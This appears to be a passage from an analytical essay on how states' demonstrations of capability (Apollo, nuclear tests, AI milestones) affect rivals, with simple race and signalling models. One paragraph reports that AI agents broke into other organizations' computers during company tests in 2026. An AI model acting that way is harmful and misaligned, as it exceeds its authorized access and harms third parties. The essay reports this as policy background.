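On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the earth. A week later Cuban forces defeated the American-backed invaders at the Bay of Pigs. The next day, 20 April, President Kennedy sent Vice President Lyndon Johnson a one-page memorandum asking whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a space laboratory, a flight around the Moon, a Moon landing, or any other programme that "promises dramatic results in which we could win".

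Wernher von Braun, the rocket designer, recommended a moon landing. In his reply to Johnson, he explained that a landing would require a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviet Union had. Neither country had such a rocket, so the Soviet lead would matter less than it did in earth orbit. A landing also fits O'Neill's theory, and O'Neill himself uses it as an example of an "all or none" achievement.

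In private, the administration was frank about seeking prestige. On 8 May James Webb, the head of NASA, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara advised that successes in space brought prestige even when their scientific, commercial or military value was marginal. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to support a Moon landing within the decade. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, he told Webb that beating the Soviets justified the expense and that otherwise "I'm not that interested in space".

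NASA put the final cost of Apollo at about $25 billion, and in 1966 the agency received more than 4 per cent of all federal spending. Domestic politics favoured the programme, because its contracts created jobs in many states and Kennedy had attacked the previous administration for falling behind the Soviet Union. But a wish to please voters does not explain the choice very well, since 58 per cent of Americans in a May 1961 Gallup poll opposed spending $40 billion to send a man to the Moon.

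The timing fits Barnhart's argument closely, although Kennedy's commitment was less firm than the speech suggests. In September 1963 he proposed at the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together, which would have meant giving up the victory he had asked for.

When Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, an estimated 600 million people watched, about a sixth of the world's population. People in other countries could also verify the landing without the television pictures. The British radio telescope at Jodrell Bank tracked the descent, and foreign observatories later bounced laser beams off a reflector the astronauts had left on the Moon.

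The effect of the Apollo 11 landing on foreign opinion is much harder to measure than the size of its audience. The crew toured more than 20 countries and drew enormous crowds. If prestige gives a country influence, some governments should have become more willing to follow Washington, but it is difficult to name one that changed a policy because of the landing. Foreign protests against the Vietnam War continued. Apollo clearly ended any impression that the Soviet Union led in space, which was Kennedy's main aim.

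### Israel and South Africa

Israel had a bomb but chose not to demonstrate it. Yitzhak Yaakov, a retired Israeli general, said in interviews published in 2017 that during the June 1967 war Israel had a plan to explode a nuclear device on a mountaintop in the Sinai desert if it was losing. Israel won in six days and never used the plan.

In 1968 Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador in Washington, told American officials that an untested, unannounced nuclear weapon did not count as "introduced" to the region. President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding along these lines on 26 September 1969. Israel would neither test nor declare a weapon, and the United States would stop pressing it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No record of their conversation is public, so historians have reconstructed the bargain from other documents.

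In one of those documents, a memorandum to Nixon that July, Kissinger wrote that the minimum American aim might be to keep Israel's possession of the bomb "from becoming an established international fact". Israel could have a reputation for nuclear weapons without the public line that O'Neill describes. Arab governments could suspect that the bomb existed without having to answer it publicly with one of their own.

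South Africa's restraint in 1977 was less voluntary, because it came under foreign pressure and could not yet have produced a nuclear explosion. That summer a Soviet satellite photographed test shafts in the Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington on 6 August, several governments protested, and on 23 August President Jimmy Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to test. South African officials later said they had planned only a rehearsal with a dummy core, because they did not yet have enough enriched uranium for an explosion.

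South Africa went on to build six nuclear weapons and kept them secret. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, the government reportedly planned to reveal the arsenal and, if necessary, drop a bomb over the ocean to frighten the United States into helping. Sagan finds this plan so strange that he thinks officials invented it after they already had the weapons. The government later cited Cuban troops in Angola as a threat, but those troops arrived in 1975, a year after Prime Minister John Vorster had approved the devices and the test site.

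### Can silence show strength?

O'Neill notes that a party can sometimes demonstrate an ability better by not using it, which economists call countersignalling. For example, a junior manager may list every qualification on a business card, while a famous professor prints only a name. Countersignalling works only if the audience has other evidence of the ability, because otherwise the professor would look like someone with no qualifications.

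Suppose rivals treat a strong state's deterrent as worth 10, a middling state's as worth 6 and a weak state's as worth nothing, and that testing lowers a state's payoff by 3. The rivals' spies always recognize a strong state as capable, never mistake a weak one for capable, and recognize a middling one 20 per cent of the time. If rivals expect only middling states to test, a middling state gets 3 from testing (6 − 3). If it stayed silent, it would have a 20 per cent chance of passing for strong, which is worth 2 on average, so it tests. A strong state gets 10 by staying silent but would get only 3 by testing, because a test would make it look middling.

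Countersignalling does not explain Israel's behaviour well. Observers have the other evidence the theory requires, since leaks and intelligence have convinced them that the arsenal exists, but the lack of a test does not make them rate the weapons more highly. The consequences of a test, including trouble with Washington and a stronger reason for Arab states to seek the bomb, are enough to explain Israel's silence. The theory explains South Africa's behaviour even less well, because South Africa stopped only after other governments had caught it preparing a test. Countersignalling is more plausible for countries that have already tested many times.

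### The testing dispute of 2025–26

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in 1992. On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had directed the Department of War, his administration's name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Energy Department, not the military, tests warheads, and that it already does so in many ways without a nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant missile tests. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said days later that the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions.

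Trump continued to say that the United States would test because others did. According to the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets, he named Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan, and said he did not want his country to be the only one that didn't test. This argument is about equal standing and would apply even if American warheads worked perfectly.

Russia's replies were mostly conditional. In November 2025 Putin told officials to draw up proposals for possible test preparations, but Moscow maintained that it would test only if another country did. A year later its envoy Mikhail Ulyanov repeated the promise of "proportionate" countermeasures, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*. Before Trump's order, Horschig (2025) had found in *Fragile Consensus?* that Russia's nuclear threats seemed most severe when its army was advancing slowly in Ukraine. This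 suggests that the threats were more a way to pressure the West than a sign that Russia was about to test.

In February 2026 a State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a magnitude 2.75 tremor at China's Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020 was almost certainly an explosion. China has denied testing and accused Washington of inventing a pretext. The Norwegian institute NORSAR told NPR that the signal was weak, came from a single station and could have been natural (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). The test-ban organization said it could not establish the cause from its data.

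The usual hard-rock formula converts a magnitude of 2.75 into only about 5 tons of TNT, although it is unreliable for such small events. An explosion in a large cavity could have been much bigger. In a 1966 American experiment, a cavity in salt reduced the signal by a factor of about 70, and a similar reduction here would raise the estimate to nearly 400 tons. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada, saying it aimed to improve detection of low-yield nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment with the accusation against China.

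In October the US government had not said clearly whether it would resume explosive nuclear tests, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to pursue talks on nuclear risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump, Putin and Xi Commit to Nuclear-Risk Dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026). North Korea's test of September 2017 was still the most recent nuclear test that any country had acknowledged.

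### What another test could tell anyone

Suppose a rival is 99 per cent sure that an American warhead design works, and that a working design passes a test 98 per cent of the time while a faulty one always fails. A success would raise the rival's confidence to 100 per cent, while a failure would cut it to about 66 per cent. The United States would therefore have almost nothing to gain and a good deal to lose by testing to demonstrate its ability. Even a success might lead people to ask why the country no longer trusted the computer simulations and small plutonium experiments it had relied on for three decades.

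A test would be better evidence of willingness, because it would show that a government was ready to break a long-standing restraint and accept the reaction. It would not show that the government would use a nuclear weapon in war. Horschig thinks a Russian test would serve mainly to intimidate the West, because Russia can maintain its arsenal without one.

Weapons designers could learn more from a nuclear test than the audience does. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China about 45, so Chinese scientists would probably gain more from a new round than American scientists would. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that other countries would follow an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up. Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organization, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that some countries might test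 for the first time. Outsiders would learn far more from a first test by a country whose ability was in doubt than from another American test.

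## When demonstrations sped up a race and when they did not

A government that sees a rival succeed learns that the technology works, which makes its own attempt look more promising. It also learns that it is behind, which may persuade it not to try. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir call these the encouragement effect and the competition effect in *Designing Dynamic Contests*.

Suppose a government values being first at 30 and a programme would cost it 10. The programme is worth starting if

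prize × chance that the technology is feasible × chance of winning > cost

If the government sees a 0.3 chance that the technology is feasible and a 0.5 chance of winning, the programme is worth 4.5 and the government stays out. A rival's demonstration then raises the chance of feasibility to 0.9. If the chance of winning falls only to 0.4, the programme is worth 10.8 and the government enters. If it falls to 0.2, the programme is worth 5.4 and the government still stays out.

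This assumes that coming second is worth nothing, but the second country to build a nuclear bomb still gets a deterrent. If second place is worth 15, a programme with a 0.2 chance of coming first is worth 0.9 × (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 15), or 16.2, and the government should go ahead. A demonstration may also change the government's view of the prize. *Fighting for Lemons* shows that losing one round of a contest can encourage a competitor, because the loss suggests that the rival values the prize highly.

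### What the models of races assume

Bimpikis and colleagues model a contest with two stages, of which the first may be impossible. Once one competitor completes the first stage, the other knows it can be done but is behind. It carries on only if the final prize is at least

(c / μ) × (1 + (2μ + r) / λ)

Here c is the cost of effort per unit of time, λ and μ are the rates at which a competitor completes the first and second stages, and r is the discount rate. The leader needs a prize of only c / μ to continue. If c is 1, λ is 0.5, μ is 0.1 and r is 0.05, the leader needs a prize of 10 and the laggard needs 15. With a prize of 12, the laggard would drop out on learning of the leader's success.

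*Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*, by Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare, reports a laboratory test of this model. Players raced to solve two puzzles, and in some games there was a 20 or 40 per cent chance that the first had no solution. Players who learned that their opponent had solved it tended to quit, and the experimenters found no evidence that the news encouraged players to continue. But only the winner earned the prize, and a player who quit could earn money elsewhere, whereas a government whose enemy has just built a bomb has no such alternative.

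Competitors can also hide their progress. In Song and Zhao's *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), a firm announces an early success to claim the reward but conceals a later one, hoping that its rival will decide the task is impossible and give up. Soviet silence could not have discouraged the United States this way in 1949, because the United States had already built an atomic bomb.

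*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models how information affects safety when two states are already racing to build a dangerous technology. Each state chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety means slower progress. The winner's safety level is the probability that the technology works without a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to both states, and losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth 1 minus "enmity", a measure of how much a state minds losing.

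The results depend on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If the state with the better performance always wins and both know each other's capability, the leader's safety is the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives the leader a safety of 0.5. A gap of 0.09 gives only 0.1, or a 90 per cent chance of disaster if the leader wins. A race therefore becomes safer when the states learn that their capabilities are far apart, and more dangerous when they learn that they are close. Over all possible gaps, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive.

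Their model leaves out the encouragement effect because in it, both states are certain that the technology can be built, and neither can stay out of the race. Their historical examples are also debatable. They suggest that the United States might have built fewer missiles if Khrushchev had backed up his boasts, but American officials kept expanding the force after they learned that the Soviet lead did not exist. They also cite the space race as a dangerous race between close rivals, but it is a better example of haste than of shared danger, because a failed satellite launch threatened hardly anyone.

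### The cases compared

| Demonstration and rival | What the rival knew before | Existing programme | Change within two years | Evidence that the demonstration caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic test, 1949: United States | Bombs worked, but it expected a Soviet one later | Atomic arsenal and early hydrogen bomb research | Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue | Strong for the timing |
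| Sputnik, 1957: United States | A Soviet satellite was likely soon | Satellites and missiles | NASA, ARPA and more research money | Strong for the agencies, moderate for the money |
| Chinese test, 1964: India | A Chinese test was likely | Civilian nuclear research | Approval of research on peaceful explosions | Strong for the approval, weak for the 1974 test |
| Indian test, 1974: Pakistan | India had the materials and skills | Bomb programme since 1972 | More money and an offer of centrifuge technology | Moderate |
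| Indian tests, 1998: Pakistan | India could make a nuclear explosion | Probably a working bomb | Tests 17 days later | Very strong for the tests |
| AlphaGo, 2016: China | Machine learning was advancing quickly | Industrial policies that included AI | Two AI plans and a megaproject | Weak to moderate |
| Google's Sycamore, 2019: China | Google was attempting the experiment | Large quantum programme | Similar and larger experiments | Moderate for the choice of experiment, weak for funding |
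| DeepSeek-R1, 2025: United States | Its own companies had similar models | The world's leading AI industry | Bans on official devices and a brief chip restriction | Strong for the bans, weak for the rest |

None of these rivals started from nothing, and most already knew that the technology was feasible. The demonstrations mainly made existing programmes more urgent or forced pending decisions. The comparison probably overstates how often demonstrations have such effects, because people remember the ones that provoked a reaction.

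The Soviet Moon programme is a better example of a demonstration discouraging a rival. After Apollo 11 landed in 1969, the Soviet Union concentrated on space stations, and in 1974 it stopped work on its Moon rocket, the N1. The failure of all four N1 test flights was also a reason to stop. But a second Moon landing would have brought much less prestige than the first, whereas the second country to build nuclear weapons still gained most of the protection it wanted.

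### American research spending, 1955–1966

Sputnik has the best budget figures of these cases. The dollar amounts below are obligations (commitments to spend), in millions, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal funding for R&D and R&D plant*. The last column is based on actual spending, as reported in *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2007, Historical Tables*. Fiscal years then ended on 30 June, so fiscal 1957 ended three months before the launch.

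| Fiscal year | Defence research | Civilian research | Total | Research as a share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 2,151 | 382 | 2,533 | 2.8% |
| 1956 | 2,535 | 453 | 2,988 | 3.3% |
| 1957 | 3,327 | 605 | 3,932 | 3.5% |
| 1958 | 3,801 | 769 | 4,570 | 3.9% |
| 1959 | 5,556 | 1,138 | 6,694 | 6.9% |
| 1961 | 7,005 | 2,054 | 9,059 | 9.0% |
| 1963 | 7,764 | 4,731 | 12,495 | 10.2% |
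| 1966 | 7,536 | 7,784 | 15,320 | 11.1% |

Total obligations rose by 70 per cent in the two years after 1957, but they had already risen by 32 per cent in the year before Sputnik. Two more years of growth at that earlier rate would have brought the 1959 total to about $6.8 billion, slightly more than the actual figure. Growth of 32 per cent a year is hard to sustain, though, and it had slowed to 16 per cent in 1958. Sputnik probably helped to raise it again, to 46 per cent in 1959.

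The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations for research and development, by type of R&D* puts the 1955 total lower, at $2,045 million, which would make growth before Sputnik even faster. Actual spending on research doubled between 1958 and 1959 while obligations grew much less, so a change in accounting may explain part of the jump in the last column.

Apollo's effect is clearer in the budget. Defence accounted for about four-fifths of the increase in federal R&D funding from 1957 to 1959, but civilian research accounted for more than nine-tenths of the increase from 1961 to 1966. Funding for space research alone grew from $777 million to $1,413 million in the fiscal year after Kennedy's Moon speech, according to the centre's *Federal funding for R&D and R&D plant, by budget function*.

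### Castle Bravo and the test ban

Some demonstrations have led to restraint, usually because they revealed a danger that their organizers had not meant to show. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons because they assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in its fuel would add much energy. Both did, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons.

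Radioactive coral dust fell on inhabited atolls to the east. The US Navy evacuated the people of Rongelap two days later, when many were already ill. The dust also covered a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, which was outside the zone the United States had told ships to avoid. Its 23 crew members had radiation sickness when they reached port on 14 March, and the radio operator died that September.

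The United States kept the bomb's design secret, but Japanese scientists could analyse the ash, and inspectors found contaminated tuna at fish markets. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in Britain, used the Japanese data to work out that much of the bomb's energy came from splitting uranium, which explained the heavy fallout.

In April 1954 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. By the following year, more than 30 million Japanese people had signed petitions against nuclear weapons. Yet the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept testing, and in 1958 they set off more than 100 explosions between them. They paused that autumn while they negotiated a ban, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

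The test-ban talks stalled over underground tests, which seismologists could not always tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and by early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year while the Soviet Union was offering three. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager to reach an agreement. In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow left underground tests out of the treaty and finished it in less than two weeks. It banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which other countries could usually detect without inspectors.

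Castle Bravo turned fallout into a political problem, but the Partial Test Ban Treaty came nine years later, after the Cuban missile crisis and the decision to exempt underground tests had made agreement possible. American leaders also hoped that a ban would make it harder for other countries to get the bomb. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not end the arms race, and the United States carried out about two-thirds of its nuclear tests after signing it.

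### The calls to slow AI development in 2026

In the summer of 2026, leading AI companies disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. Some companies paused part of their work, and several executives called for slower development. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for slower development in an essay, "We must pace the frontier", which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites alongside academic work on technology races.

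As with Castle Bravo, developers had revealed a danger by accident. But a company that slows down needs to know whether its competitors are doing the same. In the *Racing to Ruin* (2026) model, firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop only if their rivals stop too. If they cannot observe each other reliably, each keeps going in the hope that the others will stop first. AI companies could easily end up in this position, because they cannot detect a rival's secret training run.

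*The IAEA Solution* describes a different bargain, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The laggard then has a continuing reason to keep the agreement.

### Reassuring a rival that might attack first

A country that seems about to gain an overwhelming lead may provoke an attack instead of a race. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They are not certain that AI could give a country an overwhelming advantage, but think adversaries might fear that outcome enough to start a war to prevent it. American companies' achievements could add to this fear, since Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power.

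A government's willingness to make a costly gesture is poor evidence of restraint. Suppose the United States would lose 10 from a war, and an aggressive American government would gain 50 from dominating its rivals. A restrained government would give up as much as 10 for a gesture that prevented the war. An aggressive government would give up as much as 60, because it would avoid the war and then dominate its rivals. An aggressive government would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained one would.

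A penalty for breaking a promise can work if it is larger than the gain from dominance, in this case at least 50. It gives both kinds of government a reason to keep the promise, though it does not reveal which kind made it. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation would be large enough, because a country with overwhelming power might not care what others thought. Its leaders or their aims could also change once that power was within reach.

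Patell and Guest therefore explore stronger commitments. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. It could also build weapons that work only after an enemy attacks. But adversaries would have to verify that no other weapons existed, and Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today.

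More modest measures might be enough if adversaries are unsure of the danger. Suppose an adversary would lose 20 in a preventive war and 100 if the United States dominated it. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20 per cent. If it sees a 50 per cent chance that overwhelming power is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will get it, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would abuse it, the combined chance is 24 per cent, which is high enough to attack. Lowering only the last figure to 60 per cent reduces the combined chance to 18 per cent, and the adversary should not attack.

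Patell and Guest suggest reaching that point by combining diplomacy with closer congressional control over the use of force and over secret weapons programmes. They warn that new rules for secret AI weapons could backfire if adversaries took them as a sign that such weapons are on the way.
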